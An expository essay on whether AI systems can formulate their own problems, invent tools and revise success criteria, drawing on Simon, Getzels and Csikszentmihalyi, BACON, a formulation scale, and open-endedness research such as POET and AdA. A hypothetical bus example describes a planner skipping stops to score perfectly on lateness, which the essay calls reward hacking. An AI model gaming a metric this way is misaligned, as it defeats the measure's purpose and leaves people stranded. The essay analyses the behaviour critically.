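# Can AI Systems Set Their Own Problems? Problem Formulation, Tool Invention and the Revision of Success Criteria

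## What a specified task is, and what a person usually supplies

In most work by AI systems, a person picks the problem, provides the tools and decides what will count as success. Problem formulation comes before any solving and consists of identifying a question, delimiting it and explaining why an answer would matter. Researchers have long asked whether AI systems can do this themselves. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon asked whether programs could handle problems that nobody had structured for them first. Choe and Mann complained in *From Problem Solving to Problem Posing* (2012) that human designers still formulated every problem and that algorithms took each problem as given.

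Since then the problems have become much harder, and people still mostly choose them. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, a model made by Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem in 1859. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge had felt drawn to it since his student days. He guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

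### The three parts of a task

Simon listed six marks of a well-structured problem, and three of them are enough to describe most of what AI systems do. These are a starting point, a set of permitted actions that lead from one state of affairs to the next, and a success criterion, which is a rule or judgement for deciding whether a result counts as good. A specified task is one for which someone has fixed all three before the system begins.

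The rules of chess specify the starting point (the opening position), the permitted actions (the legal moves) and the success criterion (checkmate).

Software repair has the same form, though it looks less like a game. The system is given a faulty program and a set of tests that the program fails, and it may read files, edit them and run commands. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of these tasks, the system succeeds if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Somebody had to notice the fault, decide that it was a fault and write tests that would show whether it had been fixed. The tests capture only part of what a programmer wants, since some repairs that pass them are better engineered than others.

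A conjecture can be specified even more precisely. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and Mathlib is its shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project whose work included writing the Riemann hypothesis as a formal statement for Mathlib, so the criterion was in place the year before the proof arrived. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of code, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release. According to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the argument.

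Simon thought that problems hardly ever start out well structured. They become so, he wrote, "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". A person usually does this preparation.

### Models, training and graders

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the process that sets them. One kind of training, reinforcement learning, depends directly on specified tasks. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe how it works for language models. The model receives a task and a set of actions it can take. It attempts the task, and a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the strategies behind high scores more likely.

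A verifier is a grader that applies its criterion automatically, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. Its harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and memory and runs the model in a loop. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and graders that people use to compare systems.

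People write most of these tasks, and there is now a market for them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business and heard typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. The builders also have to choose the difficulty. The usual algorithms train a model by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

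### A bus that is never late

A hypothetical bus runs from a railway station to a hospital with four stops in between. The drive takes 20 minutes and each stop adds one, so the whole trip takes 24 minutes, but the timetable allows 22. When the bus sets out, it has ten passengers on board and five more are waiting at each stop. All thirty are going to the hospital. A planning system must minimise lateness on arrival, and it may choose which stops the bus serves.

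The bus arrives two minutes late if it serves every stop. If it skips two of them, it arrives on time and the system gets a perfect score, but ten people are left waiting for the next bus, which runs fifteen minutes behind, stops everywhere and gets them to the hospital at minute 39. The full service takes 30 × 24 = 720 minutes of passengers' time. Skipping the two stops raises the total to 20 × 22 + 10 × 39 = 830 minutes, and the average journey from 24 minutes to nearly 28.

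Transport operators have also scored well on a measure while failing passengers, without any help from AI. StatsChat's *Measuring what you care about* (2013) discusses a 99.9 per cent punctuality figure that counted a bus as punctual if it began its route no more than five minutes late, whatever happened afterwards. Putney News' *Exposed* reported that London bus companies face fines when a measure of excess waiting time exceeds one minute, and that buses that end their run early are left out of the measure. In Melbourne, trains skipped stations at least four times a day on average to run on time, according to a newspaper report reproduced by the campaign group YCAT. The people who complained had no stake in the score or could see the stranded passengers.

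To notice the fault by itself, a system would need information that the criterion leaves out, in this case a count of the people at the stops. The lateness figure doesn't reveal the fault, because it has fallen from two to zero, as intended. The system would also need some grasp of why lateness was measured, which was to help people get where they are going. Without that, it would not recognize ten people at a roadside as a sign that something was wrong.

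With both, it could propose passengers' journey time as a better criterion, under which skipping the two stops is 110 minutes worse. That would be criterion revision, changing the measure for a reason. Skipping the stops was reward hacking, earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

The new criterion, total journey time, also has a weakness. Suppose that only one person is waiting at each of the two stops and the other 28 are elsewhere on the route. Skipping the stops now gives a total of 28 × 22 + 2 × 39 = 694 minutes, against 720 without skipping, so skipping scores better on the criterion that was introduced to prevent it. Somebody has to judge whether two people should lose a quarter of an hour each so that 28 can save two minutes each, because more data will not settle it.

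A good result can also get a bad score. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although the user came out better off. It was Anthropic that judged the model to have done better than the test allowed.

A further step is to ask whether buses are the right solution. Suppose most of the thirty are going for a routine blood test. The drive alone takes 20 minutes, so no choice of stops can bring the average journey below that, but a nurse taking samples within five minutes' walk of each stop could. The nurse would be the better option on journey time, but the system is only allowed to choose stops, so someone has to change the task as well as the criterion.

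The cognitive scientist Vinod Goel, in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (1992), explained why this is forbidden in a game and normal elsewhere. A player who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, but an architect who persuades a client to renovate the old house instead of building a new one is still doing architecture. Goel recorded professional designers thinking aloud and found that they would try to change the constraints, or the client's expectations, to suit what they knew how to do, while people solving arithmetic puzzles did not. The detailed comparison covered only three designers and two puzzle solvers, but the difference follows from the kind of rules involved, since a puzzle is defined by its rules, while a client's wishes can be negotiated. The designers' behavior also shows that people do not always reformulate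 a problem for the client's benefit.

### A ladder of abilities

The bus case contains several abilities that discussions of AI often run together. They differ in how much a person still has to provide.

| Ability | In the bus case | What a person still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a given problem | Choose stops so as to minimise lateness | Starting point, actions and criterion |
| Goal inference | Told to "run the buses well", work out what the operator wants | The goal, though unstated |
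| Choosing among known problems | Pick the complaint most worth fixing from the operator's list | The list |
| Problem formulation | Ask whether the hospital trips are needed, and say why it matters | At most a broad area |
| Tool invention | Build a way of counting stranded passengers that nobody had provided | Often the problem itself |
| Criterion revision | Replace lateness with journey time, and give the reason | The criterion to be revised |

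The order is only rough, because a system can invent a tool for somebody else's problem. Judging by Simon's remarks on theorem proving, this might be common. A solver stuck in one logical language may switch to a truth table or borrow the plan of another proof. For Simon, ingenuity generally meant leaving the original problem space, even though the theorem stayed the same.

Goal inference means working out a goal that someone else already has. It is easy to confuse with goal setting, which means choosing what to pursue when nobody has fixed a goal. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks. A task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests check only one location. An agent can then write a correct script and still fail. It has to guess which location the task's author had in mind, and a correct guess would not show whether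 it could set a goal of its own.

Choosing a problem is also different from formulating one. Choe and Mann would not count a robot as formulating problems if it picked its questions from three ready-made types, because its real decision was when to ask each type. They also excluded active learning, in which a program selects the data it will learn from next. They thought a system was more promising if it could recognise an event around it, such as a stove on fire, as a problem, or check whether the assumptions of an existing problem were realistic.

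*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires a scientific question to be unresolved, answerable in principle and specific enough to guide an investigation. The question should also connect with existing knowledge, have consequences for other beliefs or for applications, and justify the resources needed to answer it. The paper accepts that an AI system could estimate how much uncertainty an answer would remove, but denies that a system can determine on its own which human needs should come first. That denial seems to be partly about ability and partly about who has the right to decide, and evidence about what systems can do is relevant only to ability.

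### Breadth, autonomy and formulation

A system has breadth if it can do many kinds of work. The training tasks that Barber and Denain describe began with mathematics and coding and now include finding the cheapest listing on a copy of a holiday-rental site, looking up growth rates on a simulated financial terminal and building tables in a spreadsheet. Each task comes with an instruction and a grader. A model trained on all of them can do more things for more people, but people would still have to write the success criteria for each new domain added this way.

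Autonomy, meaning long unaided work on a given goal, differs from problem formulation, though the two are easily confused because an agent that works alone for days makes many choices. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) separates them in automated science. Earlier systems could carry a project from idea to finished paper, but a person still chose where to look by naming a research subfield, a starting paper or a goal. In at least one case, people also picked which finished paper to show. In this study, a person only describes the area in a sentence or two. The agent writes candidate questions and selects one, and the researchers report every run. Across nine fields, the agent produced 77 candidates. Its instructions for writing them target faults that people identified during development, including questions whose answer follows from the definitions and questions that no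 public data could answer. The instructions therefore still contain some human judgement about what makes a good question.

Formulation needs little autonomy. A system could propose an important question in a single reply and leave the years of work to others.

### Three levels of AI involvement

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) propose a three-level scale for identifying who formulated the problem in a piece of research. They devised it for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, but nothing in it is specific to that subject.

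- **F-0, human-formulated.** A person gives the system a theorem, conjecture or construction specific enough that its job is to find a solution.
- **F-1, AI-refined.** A person supplies a domain, a broad objective or a first question, and the system proposes a subproblem, conjecture or reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research.
- **F-2, AI-originated.** With only broad guidance about the domain, the system identifies a research question and gives a substantive account of its novelty and significance before anyone selects it for investigation.

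The classification depends on where the decisive formulation came from, not on the problem's age or difficulty. Even a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture is F-0 if a person supplied the conjecture. Tian and Narayanan also exclude from F-2 restating a person's problem, generating a near variant of it, and supplying a motive after the fact. A bus planner that moved on from lateness at the hospital to lateness at the third stop would have produced a near variant. If the operator had asked for a better service and the system had proposed measuring journey time instead of lateness, that could be F-1. The question about blood tests could reach F-2 if the system had started with only "transport in this town" and had made the case for the question before anyone took it up.

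The rule about motives is needed because language models write fluent justifications, and a paragraph on why a result matters looks the same whether that reasoning guided the choice of question or was added afterwards. A finished paper therefore cannot establish F-2 by itself. Tian and Narayanan ask for substantial evidence of how the person first framed the work and of the exchanges between person and system, but many of the disclosures they examined omit those exchanges. They placed every case in their comparison at F-0.

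Even at F-2, a person still names the domain, and the definition does not require the system to make the final selection. The scale covers only where the question comes from, so a system could invent a remarkable tool, or find a serious flaw in its success criterion, and still be rated F-0.

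## Whether formulating a problem is itself problem solving

Tian and Narayanan's scale treats formulating a problem as a different contribution from solving it. Simon thought the two differed only in degree. If he was right, a good enough problem solver already has the kind of machinery it needs to formulate problems, and lacks only knowledge and computing power.

### Simon's argument

Simon thought the standard examples of well-structured problems were less well structured than they looked. In chess, the best move has an exact definition, but no player can compute it. A program has to maximise an approximate score for positions instead, and each reply from the opponent gives it a new problem. Simon concluded that chess is well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game.

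Simon then argued that people deal with openly ill-structured problems by breaking them into well-structured pieces. An architect may start with little more than a budget and a number of rooms, and with no test for a good house. But the idea of a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure. The structure brings to mind support, roofing and utilities, and the utilities include heating. For the heating, the architect can look up exact requirements, such as keeping the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. The architect now has a well-structured problem that nobody supplied. Simon found the same pattern in a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The naval chiefs named the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted, and about fourteen departments worked out the details, each with a fairly definite task.

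Simon's last step was to show that choosing the pieces needs no special faculty. In his design, an ordinary problem solver works on the current piece while a second mechanism recognises familiar features and retrieves new goals, constraints and options from memory, so the problem changes during the work. *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987) goes further and describes scientists as using rules of thumb to search spaces of problems as well as spaces of theories, experiments and instruments.

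Simon thought the programs of 1973 mostly lacked a very large memory that could keep reshaping the problem. Language models now have something like that memory, so his argument is stronger today than when he made it. In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2016) reviewed the argument after four decades of research and agreed with Simon, but added that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured.

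Simon knew that the method had two weaknesses. The pieces interact, so an architect may undo an earlier solution without noticing. And a requirement that never comes to mind goes untested, as when the planner in the bus example overlooked the people left at the stops.

Simon also answered critics who said that the "real" work lies in giving a problem its structure. He and Allen Newell argued that if this were so, a person given a series of similar puzzles would have a problem only with the first, because its structure would carry over to the rest. This argument refutes only the extreme form of the claim. Simon granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

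A larger difficulty is that both of his main examples start with a goal. A client wanted a house and the navy wanted a battleship, and all the work in each case served that goal. The examples show how a vague assignment becomes definite, but not how anyone comes to have an assignment.

### The art students

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi thought that finding a problem was an ability of its own. They called a problem "presented" if the question, the method and the standard for a good answer are all known, and "discovered" if a person has to work these out. They studied the difference at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago in the 1960s and published a book about it, *The Creative Vision*, in 1976. *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reprints a 1971 report of the experiment.

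The subjects were 31 male students in their last two years. Each came alone to a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, among them a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a gear shift and a velvet hat. He arranged whichever objects he liked on a second table and drew until he thought the drawing was finished. An observer took notes and photographs.

The researchers took three measures before the drawing began: how many objects the student handled, how unusual his choices were compared with the other students', and how closely he explored the objects. A student who only moved the objects got the lowest exploration score. Students scored higher for feeling an object's weight or texture, and higher still for experiments such as looking through the lens or folding the hat. Three more measures covered the drawing itself. Five artists and critics, who did not know whose work they were judging, then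 rated each drawing. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with originality | Correlation with craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects handled | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Unusual choice of objects | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Exploration of the objects | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| How late the drawing's final structure appeared | 0.08 | −0.18 |
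| Changing materials or rearranging objects while drawing | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Departures from the arrangement on the table | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The combined score for the first three measures correlated at 0.54 with originality and 0.28 with craftsmanship. The judges' ratings of originality and craftsmanship overlapped heavily. When the researchers held the other ratings constant, the correlation rose to 0.67 for originality and fell to −0.24 for craftsmanship. Students who explored more before drawing therefore tended to make more original drawings, but not more skilful ones.

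The difference also seemed to last. The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, the problem finders were far more successful, and eight of the eleven students who had done the least problem finding had left art. HKU's *Problem finding in art* reports that Moore found a similar pattern among middle-school writers in 1985.

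The sample was small, though, and the judges agreed only weakly. A single judge's originality rating had a reliability of 0.31, and pooling all five judges raised it to 0.69. Career success is also a doubtful measure. Women at the school had outscored the men on creativity tests and had better ratings from their teachers, but eighteen years later none of the women was known professionally, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi later recalled that the judges preferred drawings whose final form emerged late, but in the 1971 report how late the form emerged had almost no relation to originality.

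These findings are consistent with Simon's account. Picking up objects and trying them out looks a lot like search. The best single predictor of originality was something students did while drawing, so formulation continued after solving had begun, which is the alternation Simon described. How much students explored mattered for originality, but the experiment could not show whether exploring used a different mental process from drawing. It also began with an assignment to produce a drawing.

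A chapter of the book makes a stronger case against Simon. In its Spanish translation, *Encontrar problemas y creatividad*, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi (1984) argued that an artist starts with a diffuse tension that has no structure or aim, and that creative work consists in turning it into a problem. One artist was building sharp, battery-driven blades that could move around a room. Drawing on an interview with him, they connected the blades with his feeling that his father threatened his development. On this account, the artist started with only an unease and had no set of problems to search through. Simon could reply that the unease worked as a test, and that the artist tried one form after another and kept the one that fit the feeling, even if he could never write the test down.

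### BACON and the chosen data

In the 1980s the argument moved to computer programs. Simon and three colleagues had described BACON, a program that looked for laws in tables of numbers. The laws it found included Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year.

A search of this kind can be very short. Let D be a planet's distance from the Sun, with Earth's distance as 1, and P the length of its year in Earth years. Jupiter has a D of 5.20 and a P of 11.86, and Saturn has 9.54 and 29.46. Suppose the program divides two quantities that rise together and multiplies two that move in opposite directions. D and P rise together, so it computes D/P, which is 1 for Earth, 0.44 for Jupiter and 0.32 for Saturn. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them to get D²/P, which is 1, 2.28 and 3.09. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies them to get D³/P²,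 which is 1.00 for all three planets. This is Kepler's third law.

Simon took such results as evidence that discovery is ordinary problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi disagreed, and in 1988 the two argued about it in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology*. Simon accused him of glorifying unreason. Csikszentmihalyi replied that he had only pointed out what the programs lacked, including curiosity and motivation. He accepted that discovery involves a good deal of problem solving, but he thought that more creative results differ from less creative ones in how the problem was formulated.

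The first of his two specific complaints about BACON was that it found regularities only in data that its programmers had selected, knowing the regularities were there. Simon had already conceded much of this in 1987, when he compared the search for a law to a recipe for rabbit stew, which begins with catching the rabbit. He had come across suitable data only once in his career. Those data showed, among other things, that about half of the different words in a book occur once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth three times. The formula 1/(i(i+1)), where i is the number of occurrences, gives exactly these fractions. Simon may have seen data of this kind as early as 1936, in a biology book that an economist recommended, and he came back to them on and off until he found an explanation in 1954. A program given the table of word counts would have skipped most of this history.

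The second complaint was that BACON's programmers had also given it the ability to describe regularities. This complaint is too broad, because it would also apply to Kepler, who learned his mathematics from other people.

They also disagreed about how scientists choose their topics. Simon and Deepak Kulkarni had built KEKADA, a program that simulated Hans Krebs's research on how the body makes urea. When a result violated its expectations, the program searched for an explanation, so it chose its next questions within the topic. Simon explained the choice of the topic itself by saying that Krebs had a new academic post and needed a research programme. Csikszentmihalyi asked whether every academic coming up for tenure would then formulate a creative problem. Not all of them do, and needing a topic is not enough to identify a good one.

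Csikszentmihalyi thought machines might be capable of this. He wrote that BACON might begin to approach creativity once it could develop its own heuristics, carry structures from one field to another and rank problems by interest and importance. He expected that programs descended from Simon's might reach that point in the long run.

### Finding problems and inventing them

In *Problem Finding and Problem Invention*, Root-Bernstein, a scholar of scientific creativity, divides the ability to formulate problems into two parts. Problem finding is picking the most important and tractable problems out of many, while problem invention is seeing important and tractable problems where other people do not.

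Simon's account handles problem finding easily, since it amounts to ranking a list. Problem invention, which seems harder to handle, is defined partly by what other people have noticed. If a rival had seen the same problem a week earlier, the same thought would not count as invention, even though nothing in the thinker's head would have changed. The definition therefore identifies an achievement rather than a separate mental process, and Root-Bernstein planned to describe how AI systems might use rules of thumb for both finding and inventing problems. Both definitions also require the problem to be important, so applying either one requires a way to judge importance.

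The machine-learning researchers Choe and Mann ran into the same requirement. They illustrated the value of reformulation with an example from mathematics teaching, in which people who are stuck on how to prove a statement may make progress once they ask whether it can be proved at all. They suggested that a system with an overall goal could pose itself problems that gradually lead there. This is close to Simon's method, except that they wanted the new problems to differ in kind from the original one. They left open how to measure the quality of a posed problem.

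Zhang (2021), in *Problem Learning*, set out a more formal version. Researchers had found ways to automate the choice of features, model, training objective, optimisation method and evaluation metric, but people still defined the problem. Zhang proposed that machines search a space of possible problems for ones that are "valid and ethical", requirements that might rule out predicting a person's sexual orientation. These two conditions are not enough to identify problems worth solving. Sorting sentences by whether they have a prime number of letters is a clear and harmless task, but there is no reason to do it. Zhang also wanted machines to learn how to evaluate, but mainly so they could judge solutions once they had a problem.

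### Formulation as search under a measure of interest

The strongest version of Simon's view is that formulating a problem means searching over questions under a fixed measure of interest. A system solves a problem by searching for a candidate solution s that passes a test V(s), and formulates one by searching for a question q with a high score I(q). The measure I can reflect how much an answer would change, how likely an answer is and what resources it would require. The system can generate questions as it goes rather than start from a list, and the measure can be a trained sense of taste rather than a written rule. The artist's unease could count as such a measure.

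A program that enumerates conjectures fits this description exactly. Suppose it writes short statements about whole numbers and keeps those that hold for every n up to 30. It will keep "n² + n is even", which is true, and "n² + n + 41 is prime", which first fails at n = 40. It will also keep endless variants of the first, such as "n² + n + 2 is even" and "n² + n + 4 is even", which are true but not worth stating once the first is known. The programmer can improve the list a lot by adding a rule that removes statements that follow easily from others, and a preference for short statements that connect different ideas. But then most of the judgement about what is interesting has come from the programmer.

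A student who varies a textbook exercise needs less help. The exercise asks for the largest rectangular field that 100 metres of fence can enclose, and the answer is a square of 625 square metres. Changing 100 to 120 teaches the student nothing new. Dropping the word "rectangular" is much better, because a circle with the same length of fence encloses about 796 square metres, which raises the general question of which shape encloses the most. Both changes are simple edits to the exercise, so search explains how the student reached the question. But the student may recognise the better change only after trying it and being surprised by the circle, which again mixes formulating with solving. The student's standard for what is interesting also comes partly from the course, where the student learned that a general result is worth more than another number.

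The hardest case is a scientist who opens a field, and Simon gave an example from his own life. In 1935, as a student in Chicago, he studied how Milwaukee divided its playground budget between maintenance and activity leaders. He had learned in economics that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same return. He saw no sign that anyone was thinking this way, and on reflection he didn't see how they could, because nobody could weigh better leadership against more attractive playgrounds. So he asked how people reason when they cannot meet the economists' conditions for rationality. This led to his theory of bounded rationality, and he was still working on the question 52 years later.

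Much of this story supports Simon's view. His first topic came from a professor's project on school boards and city governments, and he found his own problem while working on it. He noticed a mismatch between theory and observation, and KEKADA also reacted to mismatches of this kind. But Simon admitted that he had not worked out what KEKADA would need to make the same discovery, and he wrote his account from memory half a century later, when he had a theory to defend.

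Surprise would not have been enough. Another student with the same training could have been just as surprised but concluded that Milwaukee managed its playgrounds badly and that the officials' behaviour was a mistake to correct. Simon treated it as something to explain. A defender of the reduction can say that Simon had a broader measure of interest, which gave a high score to explaining what people actually do. But one can always find, afterwards, some measure that ranks the chosen question first. Calling the choice a search explains very little unless someone can state the measure beforehand, or at least show that the person already had it.

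Reducing formulation to problem solving explains why formulation depends so much on knowledge, why people go back and forth between posing a question and working on it, and why they can get better at formulation with practice. It also removes the need for a mysterious creative faculty. But it assumes that the measure of interest is already available when the search begins.

That assumption is harmless for chess. A program only estimates how good a position is, but the result of the game corrects the estimate. But a question's value may take decades to become clear, and Csikszentmihalyi pointed out that it depends partly on the judgement of whoever has the power to accept new work. A system can learn from past questions to predict which new ones people will value. Its predictions should become less reliable as new questions differ more from past ones, and should be least reliable for a question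 like Simon's in 1935.

The system could also search for a better measure, but it would need a further standard for comparing measures. People are in the same position, since their sense of what matters comes from upbringing, training and biology. This regress therefore does not prove that machines cannot formulate problems. Whether a system can change its measure for a reason is a separate question.

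## Open-endedness defined as novelty and learnability

If formulating problems is a search under a measure of interest, somebody has to supply the measure. Research on open-endedness tries to avoid this by checking whether an observer keeps learning from what a system produces over time. The idea has roots in artificial life, a field that simulates evolution on computers. Its researchers wanted to know why most of their simulations stopped changing or repeated the same patterns while natural evolution kept producing new forms.

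Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turned the idea into two inequalities.

### The two inequalities

A system S produces a series of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃, …, which may be aircraft designs, research papers or ways of playing Go. An observer O sees them one at a time and uses a statistical model to predict later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly the observer predicts artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. E is the average over any randomness in the system.

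The system is novel to the observer if

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the observer's knowledge stays frozen at t. Whichever later artifact one picks, a less predictable one comes after it.

The system is learnable if

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

This time the artifact stays the same and the observer's knowledge grows from t artifacts to t′. Every addition has to lower the loss.

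A system that passes both tests is open-ended for that observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who follows another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes each later one less surprising.

The simplest loss that meets both the novelty and learnability conditions is ℓ(t, T) = T − t. An observer who has seen 5 artifacts has a loss of 25 on artifact 30 and 35 on artifact 40, so later artifacts are harder to predict. An observer who has seen 25 has a loss of only 5 on artifact 30.

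Hughes and colleagues also describe two television screens that each fail one of the tests. The first shows random noise. Suppose each pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) in every frame, and the observer predicts it by averaging its earlier values. After t frames, the expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25/t. It falls from 0.30 after 5 frames to 0.26 after 25, so the screen is learnable. But after any given number of frames, the expected error is the same for every future frame, so the screen isn't novel.

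On the second screen, someone keeps switching to unrelated channels. Suppose the channels get steadily harder to predict, so that the loss on channel T is T, however many channels the observer has already seen. This screen is novel but not learnable, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict later ones.

| System | ℓ(t, T) | ℓ(5, 30) | ℓ(5, 40) | ℓ(25, 30) | Novel | Learnable |
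|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest passing case | T − t | 25 | 35 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Random noise | 0.25 + 0.25/t | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | No | Yes |
| Unrelated channels | T | 30 | 40 | 30 | Yes | No |

A system as dull as a running total of coin tosses, with one added for heads and one subtracted for tails, can produce the loss in the top row. The best prediction of a later total is the current total, and its expected squared error is T − t, so the inequalities as written classify the running total as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues suggest that subtracting an estimate of the irreducible randomness from the loss may help in practice. This would exclude the running total, because all the uncertainty about later totals comes from future tosses.

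The inequalities also set no minimum amount of novelty. A loss of 1/t − 1/T passes both tests, but after an observer has seen 100 artifacts, the loss on any later artifact is below 0.01, so for practical purposes the system no longer surprises the observer.

The definition doesn't mention interest, but the observer supplies a measure of it by choosing the loss, which determines which features of an artifact are worth predicting. A student, for example, might ignore a paper's font and pay attention to its method. The system doesn't need its own measure of interest. Hughes and colleagues add that the observer must fix the loss without knowing the system, since otherwise the observer could ignore the artifacts and declare their own inventions novel and learnable.

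Whether a system is open-ended also depends on what the observer knows and can learn. A mouse would find a series of aircraft designs unpredictable but could learn nothing from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand all the designs and find none of them new. The same series could be open-ended for an engineering student.

### POET, AdA and AlphaGo

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) describe a program that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. Once a walker does well enough on its course, POET makes altered copies of the course, for example with taller stumps or wider gaps. It discards copies that are too hard (the walker scores below 50) or too easy (above 300), and favours the most unusual of the rest. Each course has its own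 walker, which POET keeps training. From time to time, POET tests walkers on other courses, and if one does better than a course's own walker, POET replaces that walker with a copy of the better one.

These transfers led to solutions that nobody had planned. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349, compared with 309 for the shuffling walker after the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues turned off transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

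New walkers trained directly on three of POET's difficult courses reached best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the pass mark of 230 that POET's own walkers had exceeded. A fall carries a 100-point penalty, so the new walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles.

POET therefore produces courses that help in reaching later ones, and Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for a person trying to predict them. But people fixed the walker's body, the reward for moving forward, the pass mark and the limits on difficulty. They also chose the five features that could vary, such as the height of stumps and the roughness of the ground, and set a maximum for each. All the courses are versions of one problem, getting to the far end without falling over.

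POET eventually ran out of new courses. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), Wang, Lehman and colleagues counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that POET went on to solve. In the original program, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. They then replaced the five features with a small neural network that can in theory draw any landscape. They also replaced the hand-written measure of novelty with one that treats a course as different if it changes the ranking of the walkers. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised might come last on flat ground and first among high stumps.

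With these changes, the count was still rising when the runs ended after 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. But Wang and colleagues expected it to level off eventually, because the walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrain.

AdA, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), has a much larger supply of tasks. It moves around a simulated three-dimensional world, and each task combines a layout with a game. The game sets a goal and rules, which may be hidden. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The team generated 50,000 layouts and 500,000 games before training began, which gives 25 billion combinations. A program then picked tasks at the edge of what AdA could do.

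AdA learned to experiment on new tasks. It tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked and then refined its method, at about the same pace as human players. But its skills depended on which tasks were in the training pool. One test task required using an object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training, and AdA could not solve it, although people could. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks also did better on new tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million.

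Hughes and colleagues consider AdA open-ended to a person trying to predict what it will be able to do next, but only for about a month of training. After that, its novelty starts to level off because the range of tasks and the size of its neural network are both limited. They call AdA finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of one month.

Their third example is AlphaGo, which trained by playing Go against itself. The artifacts are the successive players it produced. These players won with moves that professionals would rarely have considered. People who studied the moves played better against AlphaGo, but it kept finding new ways to beat them. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended but narrow, since it can't discover anything outside Go. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it, and an average player would eventually stop learning from it. The definition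 also doesn't require a system to explore everything. Researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and even amateurs could learn them.

In all three cases the success criterion stayed the same. A system can therefore meet the definition without formulating any problem, because the definition considers only how predictable the system's products are, not why any of them matters. A problem can also be formulated without open-endedness. Simon's question about the Milwaukee playgrounds was a single artifact, and he would have formulated a problem even if he had never asked another, whereas open-endedness requires an endless series. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) calls the definition behavioural and argues that, internally, a system must expand the space in which it represents things if it is to keep producing new ones. This expansion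 is closer to problem formulation. In the bus example, a planner that could describe only stops and times could never have proposed a nurse.

### The argument about fixed training data

Hughes and colleagues also argue that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended for any observer who could model their training data. Developers typically train such a model on a fixed collection of data. Since the model has learned the patterns in that data, a capable observer could learn them too. After that, the model's outputs would still vary, like those of the noisy screen, but later outputs would be no harder to predict than earlier ones.

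Human readers may not notice this, because their memory is limited. Someone who reads a fixed copy of Wikipedia in a suitable order might find it open-ended for a long time. Learnability fails once their memory is full, because a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder again. Hughes and colleagues think a model can seem open-ended to people for a similar reason, and that its limits show when the subject is narrow. They gave the example of planning, which the models of the time did poorly.

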